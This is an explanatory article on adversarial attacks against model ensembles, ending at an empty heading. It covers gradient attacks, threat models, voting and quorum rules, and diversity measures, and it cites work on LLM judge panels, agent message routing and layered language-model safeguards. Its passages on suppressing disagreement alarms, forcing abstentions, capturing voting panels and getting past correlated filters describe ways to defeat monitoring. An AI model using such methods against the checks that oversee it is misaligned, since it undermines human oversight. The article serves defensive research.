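# Attacks on the consensus of model ensembles, and diversity as a defence

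## Ensembles, adversarial inputs and the attacker's aims

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models whose outputs a system combines into one decision. Each model is a member, and the method of combining the outputs, such as averaging or a majority vote, is the aggregation rule. Engineers use ensembles to classify images, to detect malware and phishing pages, and to estimate how much to trust a prediction. An attacker who controls the input can make the members agree on a wrong answer, make them disagree so that the system gives no answer, or hide a disagreement that would have raised an alarm. A common defence is diversity, the extent to which members err on different inputs. Much of the research is about whether diverse members are hard to fool at the same time, and whether disagreement among them reveals an attack.

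### From scores to a joint decision

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes. A neural network first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. For a picture of a horse, the probabilities might be 0.90 for horse, 0.07 for deer and 0.03 for airplane, which gives the label "horse" with a confidence of 0.90.

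*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed ensembles as a remedy for neural networks' tendency to be overconfident. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained the same kind of network several times, each time with different random starting weights and the training data in a different order, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They recommended five networks as the default. People had long combined models to improve accuracy, and the paper showed that doing so also gives good estimates of uncertainty, with higher values on inputs unlike the training data.

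Averaging probabilities is one aggregation rule among several. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, write the three common ones as a single formula:

$$f_E(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g\big(f_m(x)\big)$$

Here M is the number of members, f_m(x) gives the logits of member m on input x, and g is the function the ensemble applies to each member's logits before combining them. The ensemble averages logits if g leaves them unchanged, averages probabilities if g is softmax, and counts votes if g keeps only each member's top class.

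Disagreement is the extent to which the outputs of an ensemble's members differ on one input, and the variance of their predictions is a simple measure of it. Some systems set a quorum, the number of matching votes needed before the ensemble gives an answer. If agreement or confidence is too low, the system abstains from answering and passes the input to a fallback, which may be a person, a larger model or a safe default.

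### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gives the wrong output. Attacking a trained model this way is called evasion, while poisoning attacks corrupt the training. Evasion is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates early known instances to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when researchers demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep networks. They searched for the change to an image that most increased the network's prediction error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image.

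In a typical case from *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020), a classifier correctly labelled a picture of a horse with a confidence of 0.983. The classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each of eleven attacks on the picture changed the label to "bird" or "airplane", some with a confidence of 1. The problem persists after a decade of defences, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

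"Slightly" needs a number. If x is the original input and x′ the changed one, the usual requirement is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is the perturbation limit and p selects the way of measuring size. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an L∞ limit of 0.01, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than one hundredth. A success rate therefore means little without its norm and its ε. The norm is also only a stand-in for what a person would fail to notice, or would not mind.

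*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how such small changes can add up across the many values in an input. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with an average weight size of 0.1, a shift of 0.01 per value moves the total by about 3, although no single pixel has visibly changed. The paper argues that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen inside them.

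The argument led them to the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the output of a model with parameters θ moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to x shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM is designed to be fast and does not try to find the smallest change that works.

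Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps in place of one large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations and α is the step size. After each step, the projection Π pulls the image back to the nearest point inside the limit, and the next step uses a fresh gradient. To test how good PGD's inputs are, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained networks on PGD's output, and the best of these networks still classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attacks the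 paper tried. That figure is a robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit, so a stronger attack can only lower it.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas require the gradient, and therefore access to the model. A white-box attacker has this access and fully knows the architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, but can often submit inputs and read the outputs. Even so, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

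A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, craft an adversarial example against it, and submit the result to the real target. This works because inputs crafted to fool one model tend to fool others too, a property called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues found in early work on adversarial examples that a perturbation made for one network also fooled a second network trained on different data.

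Gray-box knowledge lies between the two extremes. For an ensemble, it can mean that the attacker has access to some members but not others. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) measured the effect of such access on SHIELD, a defence for image classifiers that uses a four-member ensemble. An attacker who understood the defence but had access to only one member reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 20.33% on average. Access to all four reduced it to 1.7%, so one member was enough to do most of the damage. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label succeeded less often against a second version of the ensemble, whose members had less correlated weights.

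In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence. Someone may know every parameter of a system with a disagreement alarm and still run ordinary PGD, which ignores the alarm. An adaptive attacker includes the alarm in the objective that the attack optimises. This difference explains much of the false confidence in the field, where Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound under weak tests and fell to stronger attacks.

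Outside the laboratory, attackers often work without gradients or norm limits. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports on a commercial detector of phishing web pages. According to a summary by Vassilev and colleagues, the detector is an ensemble whose members examine different aspects of a page's image, and it sends uncertain inputs to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, the investigators identified 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring pictures. The detector did not accept these pages as legitimate, but they took up the analysts' time. Gradient attacks are still useful for measuring the worst case, though the evidence from them is lopsided. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 89%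 tested only neural networks and 63% concentrated on computer vision.

### Three aims against an ensemble

An attack on integrity makes a system give a wrong answer, while an attack on availability keeps it from giving a useful one. Against a single classifier that must always choose a label, an attacker using adversarial examples can mainly attack integrity. Against an ensemble that can abstain, the attacker can also attack availability by making it abstain. If the ensemble monitors disagreement, the attacker can target the monitor too.

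In this example, a five-member ensemble classifies a photograph of a horse. The system returns a label when at least three votes match, and otherwise abstains and refers the photograph to a person. It also raises an alarm when two or more members vote against the leading label, or when no label leads. The votes below are invented.

| Situation | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Answer | Alarm |
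|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged photograph | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | no |
| One member fooled | airplane | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | no |
| Wrong agreement | airplane | airplane | airplane | horse | horse | airplane | yes |
| Forced disagreement | airplane | airplane | bird | horse | horse | none | yes |
| Suppressed disagreement | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane | no |

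An attack that makes the ensemble agree on a wrong label is an attack on integrity. The attacker needs a quorum of members to choose the same wrong label, so pushing them towards different ones, such as "airplane", "bird" and "frog", does not help. The quorum determines how many members the attacker must move. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a detector that combines verdicts from several layers of one language model, where an attacker likewise has to flip a set number of verdicts at once.

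Forcing an ensemble's members to disagree is an attack on availability. Scattered errors help the attacker here, because they make the ensemble abstain rather than give a false label. One abstention does little harm, but a steady supply can overwhelm whoever handles them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes the general version, an underconfidence attack, which raises a system's reported uncertainty. Its example is a tool that outlines tumours for a doctor. If the tool reports high uncertainty on clear cases, the doctor spends time on scans that didn't need a second look.

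Suppressed disagreement removes the warning that a split vote gives. In the table, it moves the last two members to the wrong label, completing the shift that began with wrong agreement. But the attacker need not have caused the error. Ledda and colleagues use the term overconfidence attack for an input change that lowers reported uncertainty, whether or not the prediction is correct. Their example is a system that counts people in a crowd from surveillance video, where bad light already makes the count too low. High uncertainty would warn the officers to disregard the count, and an attacker who removes this warning leaves them relying on a wrong number. Similarly, if the photograph of the horse had been taken at dusk, the members might have split between "horse" and "deer" without an attack, and the attacker would only have had to move the "horse" votes to "deer".

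An attacker can suppress disagreement between an ensemble's members without removing their errors, because disagreement and error are different quantities. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), a paper on ensembles that predict which of two responses is better, uses disagreement as a warning sign because the system can compute it without knowing the right answer. The paper calls the link between disagreement and error heuristic, since members may agree on a wrong preference or disagree while their average is right. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) notes that attacks may likewise produce confident, matching, wrong predictions, which a check on disagreement alone would not reject.

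### A fooled member and a failed decision

In the second row of the table, member 1 fails completely, but the ensemble's answer does not change. Success against one classifier therefore does not carry over directly to the ensemble.

Conversely, and less intuitively, an ensemble can give the wrong label even when most of its members are correct. Suppose the ensemble averages probabilities for an image of a horse. Three members are narrowly right, giving horse 0.55 and airplane 0.45, while the other two give horse 0.05 and airplane 0.95. The average is 0.35 for horse and 0.65 for airplane, so the ensemble answers "airplane", whereas a majority vote would have returned "horse". If three members are instead narrowly wrong and two are emphatically right, the average is correct and the vote fails. Yu and colleagues observed both patterns in ensembles built to resist attack. Against ensembles that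 combine logits, their attack could succeed while a majority of members still gave the correct label. An attacker therefore doesn't need to defeat the members one by one, and the number of fooled members may be the wrong measure for a defender to use.

How much protection the extra members give depends on whether one perturbation fools many of them. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) derives that if members fail independently and an attack fools each of them less than half the time, the chance that a majority fails shrinks exponentially as the ensemble grows. Goodfellow and colleagues found much less protection in an early test on twelve MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. FGSM examples crafted against the whole ensemble gave the ensemble an error rate of 91.1%, and examples crafted against a single member still gave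 it an error rate of 87.9%.

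## How the voting rule decides what an attack must achieve

The number of members an attacker has to fool depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | How the ensemble answers | When the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The class with the highest average score | A wrong class has a higher average than the correct one |
| Plurality | The class with the most votes, even if that is less than half | A wrong class has more votes than any other |
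| Majority | The class with more than half of the votes, if there is one | More than half of the members choose the same wrong class |
| Quorum | The class with at least q votes; otherwise it abstains | At least q members choose the same wrong class |
| Unanimity | The class that every member chooses; otherwise it abstains | Every member chooses the same wrong class |
| Weighted voting | As in plurality or majority, but some votes count for more | Members with enough combined weight choose the same wrong class |

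A quorum rule can require anything from a majority to unanimity. In Jonas and Evans's *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020), the system rejects an input that gets no majority, whereas Wei and Liu count the lack of a majority as an error. A split vote is therefore a loss of availability in the first case and of integrity in the second.

Under plurality, an attacker must overcome the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Each vote moved from the correct class to that rival narrows the lead by two. If five members all vote "horse", the attacker has to move three of them. If ordinary errors have already split the vote into two for "horse" and one each for "deer", "bird" and "airplane", moving one vote from "horse" to any of the others is enough.

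Weighted voting can also reduce the number of members an attacker must fool. Suppose one member of five has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.15 each. The heavy member and any one other hold 0.55 of the weight, so fooling those two is enough, whereas an equal vote would require three. Wei and Liu mention a member's confidence in its top class as a possible weight. This is risky under attack because an altered input can change the confidence as well as the label.

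### What a stricter quorum buys

Suppose an ensemble has n members, all correct at first, and needs q matching votes to answer, where q is more than n/2. To make it abstain, the attacker must bring the correct votes down to q − 1, which takes n − q + 1 changed votes. To make it give a wrong answer, the attacker must change q votes, all to the same wrong class. The two numbers add up to a constant:

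$$(n - q + 1) + q = n + 1$$

Raising the quorum by one therefore means that an attacker must corrupt one more vote to produce a wrong answer, but one fewer to force an abstention. A stricter quorum improves integrity but reduces availability.

Ordinary errors lower both numbers. If e members already vote for the same wrong class without any attack, the attacker needs only n − q + 1 − e further changes to force abstention and q − e to force that wrong answer. For five members:

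| Quorum | Changes for abstention | Changes for a wrong answer | Abstention, after one ordinary error | Wrong answer, after one ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The last two columns apply when the attacker aims for the class that the mistaken member has already chosen. Under unanimity, a single member's mistake makes the ensemble abstain even without an attack.

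With five voters and a quorum of three, an attacker needs to control three voters either to force a result or to block one. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of majority rule to protect messages between language-model agents from tampering in transit. The sender transmits one message over several routes, and the receiver accepts it only if more than half of the routes report the same fingerprint. An attacker who controls fewer than half of the routes can neither alter the message nor block it. In tests with five routes, attacks never succeeded with two routes compromised and always succeeded with three. Lun and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, and that routes that fail by accident count towards the same limit as routes under attack.

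The number of routes can be misleading, though. If all five run through one provider, an attacker who compromises that provider controls all five. If they are split two, two and one among three providers, the system survives the loss of any single provider. Lun and colleagues ran their tests over one shared backend, so they did not test whether real routes are independent. Similarly, five votes from models with a common weakness may be worth little more than one.

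Distributed computing has a similar trade-off. *Basilic* (2022) studies protocols that computers use to reach agreement. It derives how many machines that send false messages, and how many that are merely faulty, a system can tolerate at each voting threshold between n/2 and n. A higher threshold protects against conflicting decisions but makes the system easier to stall.

Jonas and Evans measured how often an ensemble that requires unanimity rejects unaltered MNIST digits. They trained ten networks, each to resist attacks that start from one particular digit. Requiring all ten to agree brought the error rate down to 0.1%, but the ensemble rejected 9.7% of the digits. Averaging the same ten networks gave an error rate of 1.5% and no rejections. When unanimity was required of smaller ensembles, two networks rejected 5.0% of the digits and five rejected 8.1%. These rates are high for a dataset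 as easy as MNIST, and for harder tasks Jonas and Evans suggest letting a small fraction of the members disagree. With five members, lowering the quorum from five to four raises the number of votes an attacker must change to block an answer from one to two, but it also weakens the protection against wrong answers. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm an abstention does.

An attacker usually submits a single input, which has to change all the necessary votes at once. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of an odd number of members keep the correct answer under every permitted change, the majority vote keeps it too. The converse does not hold, because an attacker may be able to fool each of five members separately and still fail against the vote if no single change fools three of them at once.

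### One member can decide an average

Averaging the members' probabilities can pick the wrong class even when most members are right, as in the earlier horse example. One confident member can be enough to cause this. If three members in a two-class problem give the correct class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, the mean is 0.403, so the ensemble picks the wrong class.

Averaging probabilities at least limits the damage, because no probability can fall below 0. If one member gives the correct class 0 and the other n − 1 each give it p, the average stays above one half as long as

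$$p > \frac{n}{2(n-1)}$$

Suppose an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, and an attack makes one member put all of its probability on a wrong class. The correct class is still certain to win if each of the other members gives it more than 75% in an ensemble of three, 62.5% in an ensemble of five, or about 56% in an ensemble of ten. There is no such threshold when the ensemble sums logits, because one member's logits can be arbitrarily large. If nine members each favour the correct class by 2 and the tenth favours a wrong one by 20, the wrong class wins by 2.

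In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different defence, by adding their logits. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the ensemble had a robust accuracy of 51.9%, lower than the 54.86% of its best member alone. On the adversarial images made against the summed logits, two of the networks were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time, and its logits shifted the sum towards the wrong class. With a majority vote over the same three networks, robust accuracy was 57.4% under the strongest attack the researchers found.

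Part of that gain could come from weaker attacks. A vote count has no useful gradient, so Devvrit and colleagues had to devise new attacks for it, and a stronger one might lower the 57.4%. They also tested ensembles whose members had robust accuracies within 0.7 percentage points of each other. The best summed ensemble then reached 57.9% and the voting ensembles 59.17%. This much smaller gap is what one would expect if a single weak member had caused most of the earlier gap.

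Panels of language models that grade other models' answers have the same weakness when they report the average score. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove that if one judge can fail in a biased way, the error of the average has no upper limit, however large the panel is. The proof allows scores outside the grading scale, which can occur when software misreads a judge's output. If four judges give a 3 and the fifth score is read as 300, the mean is 62.4. Judges can also fail without an attacker. Across 13 judges, the software could not read 3.4% of results on one benchmark and recorded them as zeros. For the smallest judge, the rate reached 33% on multilingual prompts.

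Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. The error then stays bounded as long as fewer than half the judges are corrupted, the same limit as in a yes-or-no vote. CrossMax, a rule for image classifiers, is also meant to stop one member from dominating. It rescales the members' outputs before taking a median.

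Averaging is still better in some conditions. Acharya and colleagues found it statistically optimal when judges' errors are small and centred on the truth. In the experiments in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024), averaging did well with few adversaries, even beating the paper's own robust method, but got much worse as their number grew. The majority vote still did well, mainly because the individual models were very accurate.

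### Captured committees and close cases

Some systems draw a new panel for each decision from a large pool of models, and an attacker may control part of the pool. In *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (August 2026), Lago, Castellana and Nemše study panels that vote to accept or reject a proposed answer. They distinguish capturing a panel, where the attacker holds more than half of the seats, from tipping a case on which the honest members were already divided.

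If the attacker controls a share α of the pool, and the system draws an odd number K of members independently, the probability of capture is

$$P_{\text{capture}} = \Pr\left\{\text{Binomial}(K, \alpha) \ge \tfrac{K+1}{2}\right\}$$

This probability is the same for every case. The probability of overturning a decision depends on how clear the case is. Let an honest member support the decision that the honest pool as a whole would reach with probability 1/2 + γ. The attacker's members always vote against it, so the probability that the panel decides the other way is

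$$P_{\text{overturn}} = \Pr\left\{\text{Binomial}\big(K, (1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}+\gamma)\big) < \tfrac{K+1}{2}\right\}$$

For an attacker with a fifth of the pool, the formulas give:

| Event | 7 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker holds most of the seats | 3.3% | almost 0% |
| The panel overturns a close case (60% honest support), no attacker | 29.0% | 2% |
| The panel overturns a close case, with the attacker | 54.4% | 66% |
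| The panel overturns a clear case (95% honest support), with the attacker | 6.2% | almost 0% |

With seven members, the attacker captures about one panel in thirty but overturns the close case more than half of the time. Enlarging the panel makes it harder to capture but makes the close case easier to overturn. The vote shares in a larger panel tend to be closer to those in the pool, where only 48% of votes (0.8 × 0.6) go the honest way. The break-even point is γ = α/(2(1 − α)), which here means 62.5% support among honest members. Below that level, adding members helps the attacker overturn the case.

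An attacker who can change a vote after the draw does not need to control any of the pool. In the close case, flipping one vote cast for the honest decision in a seven-member panel raises the failure rate from 29% to 58%.

How much this matters depends on how many cases are close. Lago and colleagues ran a pilot in which 40 language-model runs voted on each of 50 cases. On 47 of the cases, a panel of seven drawn from these votes would match the decision of all 40 at least 99% of the time. After an attacker changed four of the 40 votes on every case in the most harmful direction, the number of such cases fell to 44. The cases were selected by hand, so the proportions may not carry over to real workloads. The analysis also does not measure whether the original 40 votes led to the right decision. Lago and colleagues work for the developer of GenLayer, a network that uses such panels, and they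 say their curves do not guarantee its security.

### Consistency in place of counting

A system can also combine predictions by checking which of them fit together. Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with vote counting in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*. Their six object detectors for simulated aerial images were each trained on one kind of weather.

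The method first filters out suspicious predictions. Each detector represents an object as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a separate error detector compares it with typical embeddings of each class from training. An optimiser then chooses which detectors to trust on which classes, so as to label as many objects as possible while keeping conflicts, where one object gets two labels, within a set limit. If an object still has several possible labels, the method uses the most confident detector's label.

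The simulated attack picks three of the six detectors at random and makes them all output the same wrong class for an object. The attack rate is the probability that this happens to a given object. The other three detectors can at best tie the vote, and if one of them misses or mislabels the object, the wrong class wins. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over 15 test sets. F1 combines the share of reported labels that are right with the share of objects that get the right label, and a perfect score is 1.

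| Rule | No attack | Attack rate 0.3 | Attack rate 0.6 | Attack rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, with confidence deciding ties | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Plurality, with confidence deciding ties | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Plurality, without that tie-break | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Vote only if at least four detectors find the object | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Without an attack, consistency has no advantage over plurality. At the highest attack rate, consistency loses a third of its score and plurality loses nearly half. Requiring four detectors to find the object lowers the score a lot even without an attack, and adds no robustness to make up for it. However, this rule sets a minimum number of detections, not of matching labels, so it is a poor test of a true quorum.

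The consistency rule relies on the attacker changing only the labels. A vehicle relabelled as a pedestrian still has a vehicle's embedding, so the error detector can find the mismatch. Confidence scores help for a similar reason, and they account for the entire 0.10 gap between the two plurality rules at the highest attack rate. An attacker who altered the image could change the embedding and confidence as well as the label, and an adaptive attacker would aim for an embedding typical of the wrong class. Leiva and colleagues tested only label flips. They also used the objects' true positions to remove detections that matched no real object, which a deployed system could not do.

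The error detector flags, on average, only about a fifth of ordinary mistakes, and the optimiser can help only when the detectors disagree. In another test, with one colour-camera detector and one infrared detector that almost never disagreed on unaltered images, the consistency rule scored 0.67, the same as plurality and slightly below the infrared detector alone. If an attack made every detector give the same wrong label, the optimiser would have no conflict to resolve, and only the error detector could catch the mistake.

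## Diversity and the argument that members fail independently

No aggregation rule helps when every member gives the same wrong answer. The case for ensembles as a defence is that this should be rare if the members are diverse. As Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, put it, a perturbation can mislead one network without consistently fooling the others, so a defender should look for members whose failures are as independent as possible. The argument has three premises:

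1. An attack fools each member only some of the time.
2. The inputs that fool one member are mostly not the inputs that fool another.
3. The attacker cannot search for an input that fools enough members at once.

If all three hold, the ensemble is harder to fool than its members. A defender can check the first two by running a fixed set of attacked inputs through the members and recording the errors. That test cannot show that a search would fail, because the result depends on what the attacker knows and tries. Liu and colleagues report promising early results against an attacker who knows nothing about the ensemble's strategy, structure or parameters, which is the easiest case for the defender.

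### Measuring diversity

The common measures of diversity compare two members at a time and use only whether each was right or wrong. Let N11 be the number of inputs that both members get right, N00 the number that both get wrong, N10 the number that only the first gets right, N01 the number that only the second gets right, and N the total number of inputs.

| Measure | Formula | More diverse if |
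|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | (N10 + N01) / N | higher |
| Double-fault rate | N00 / N | lower |
| Q-statistic | (N11·N00 − N10·N01) / (N11·N00 + N10·N01) | lower |
| Kappa | (A − C) / (1 − C) | lower |

In the formula for kappa, A is the share of inputs on which two members are both right or both wrong, and C is the share expected if their errors were independent. Q and kappa are around 0 for independent members, positive for members that tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative for members that tend to fail on different ones.

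None of the four measures depends on which wrong answer a member gives. If one member calls a horse a deer and another calls it an airplane, the pair counts as a double fault, even though the two votes do not add up to a quorum for any wrong class. The measures can therefore overstate the risk of a wrong answer, though not the risk of an abstention.

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested how well ten measures, including versions of these four, predict what an ensemble gains from voting. One of their examples has three members that each classify 18 of 30 objects correctly:

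| Pair | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Disagreement | Double-fault rate | Q | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | −0.72 | −0.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The majority vote is right on only 17 objects, one fewer than each member gets right alone, even though the ensemble looks diverse by its average Q of −0.16. On eight objects, member 3 is right, but members 1 and 2 are both wrong and outvote it. The average Q does not show how often those two fail together.

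A diversity measure can also stay the same while the ensemble's accuracy collapses. If two of three members are always right and the third is always wrong, the majority vote is always right. If a copy of the bad member replaces one of the good ones, the vote is always wrong, but the average pairwise disagreement is still two thirds.

Kuncheva and Whitaker found that the diversity measures closely tracked the gain from voting under artificial conditions. In simulated ensembles whose members were about equally accurate and about equally dependent on each other, every measure had a rank correlation above 0.93 with that gain. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the ensembles in the same order.) When they listed all 563 possible ensembles of three members with an accuracy of 0.6 on 30 objects, without requiring the pairs to be equally dependent, the correlations fell to between 0.51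 and 0.74. Even so, the vote always beat the individual members above a certain level of diversity. For 14,700 ensembles trained on real breast-cancer data, the correlations with the majority vote's gain over its best member were only 0.17 to 0.38 in size.

The double-fault rate sometimes did much better. For ensembles of nine neural networks on speech data, its correlation with the accuracy of the majority vote was −0.95. Shipp and Kuncheva found that, of ten measures, only the double-fault rate and one called difficulty correlated reasonably well with the results of majority voting. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy. A high diversity score is therefore weak evidence about an ensemble even on ordinary inputs.

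### The probability of joint failure

If two members receive the same input and fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For two equally accurate members, ρ equals kappa. If each fails 30% of the time and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail on 9% of inputs. With a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216, more than twice as high.

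A second member still has some value when its failures are correlated with the first's. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to the filters that developers put around language models, and point out that a second filter helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the second member stops 28% of the inputs that fool the first, compared with 70% if the two were independent.

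Correlations are hard to compare between pairs with different failure rates. If one member fails on 30% of inputs and the other on 10%, both can fail on at most 10% of inputs, so ρ cannot exceed about 0.51. For this pair, a ρ of 0.5 would mean that the worse member also fails on nearly every input where the better one fails.

The formula also requires both members to see the same input. Researchers often attack each member separately and then correlate the results, but then different inputs fool the two members. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that such a test measures which tasks are vulnerable for both members, which does not determine how often a single input defeats both. Among seven safeguards, they found no pair whose correlation under separate attacks could be distinguished from the correlation between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard.

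### From pairs to a majority

Five independent members that each fail 30% of the time produce a wrong majority with probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.3)^i(0.7)^{5-i} \approx 0.163$$

Now suppose that on 20% of inputs a shared weakness makes all five fail. For each member to fail 30% of the time overall, it must fail on 12.5% of the remaining inputs. If those failures are independent, the majority fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.016, or about 0.213. More members reduce only the second term:

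| Members | Majority fails, independent members | Majority fails, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| 11 | 0.078 | 0.201 |
| 21 | 0.026 | 0.200 |

With three members, the two ensembles fail almost equally often. With 21, the one with the shared weakness fails nearly eight times as often as the other. A defender who tests a small ensemble and assumes independence when enlarging it could therefore badly underestimate how often the larger one will fail.

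Two theorems in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which first appeared in November 2025, cover these cases more generally. A Rashomon set is the collection of models whose performance on a task is close to the best achievable, though they may reach their answers in different ways. The first theorem assumes that an odd number k of such models fail independently, each with probability at most p, where p is below one half. Then

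$$P(\text{majority fails}) \le \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

For p = 0.3, this limit is 0.65 with five members, 0.16 with 21 and 0.00015 with 101. It is far above the exact values for small ensembles, but it falls exponentially as members are added.

The second theorem allows the failures of any two members to have a correlation of up to ρ. The share of members that an attack fools then has a variance of at most

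$$V = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

and the limit on the majority's failure rate becomes

$$P(\text{majority fails}) \le \frac{V}{V + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}$$

As k grows, this limit approaches a value above zero. With p = 0.3, that value is 5% for a correlation of 0.01 and 34% for a correlation of 0.1. In the shared-weakness example, where the correlation between two members is 0.58, it is 75%, although the true failure rate tends to 20%. The theorem guarantees little unless the correlation is very small. The shared-weakness example shows that correlated ensembles can keep failing as k grows, though the theorem does not prove that they must.

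### Correlated errors between language models

Measurements suggest that it is hard to get small correlations between language models' errors, even without an attacker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. It was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after excluding those whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the variance of the error by only 15% if the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% if it is 0.2.

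*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, across three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. This measure is closer to what matters for a quorum. The models agreed substantially on their errors. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee diversity.

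More accurate models also had more correlated errors. If this pattern has continued, replacing an ensemble's members with more accurate ones makes each member fail less often but makes the remaining failures more alike. These studies used ordinary questions, so they do not measure how often one attack would fool several models, but they do show that a defender cannot simply assume that members fail independently.

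### When the attacker chooses the input

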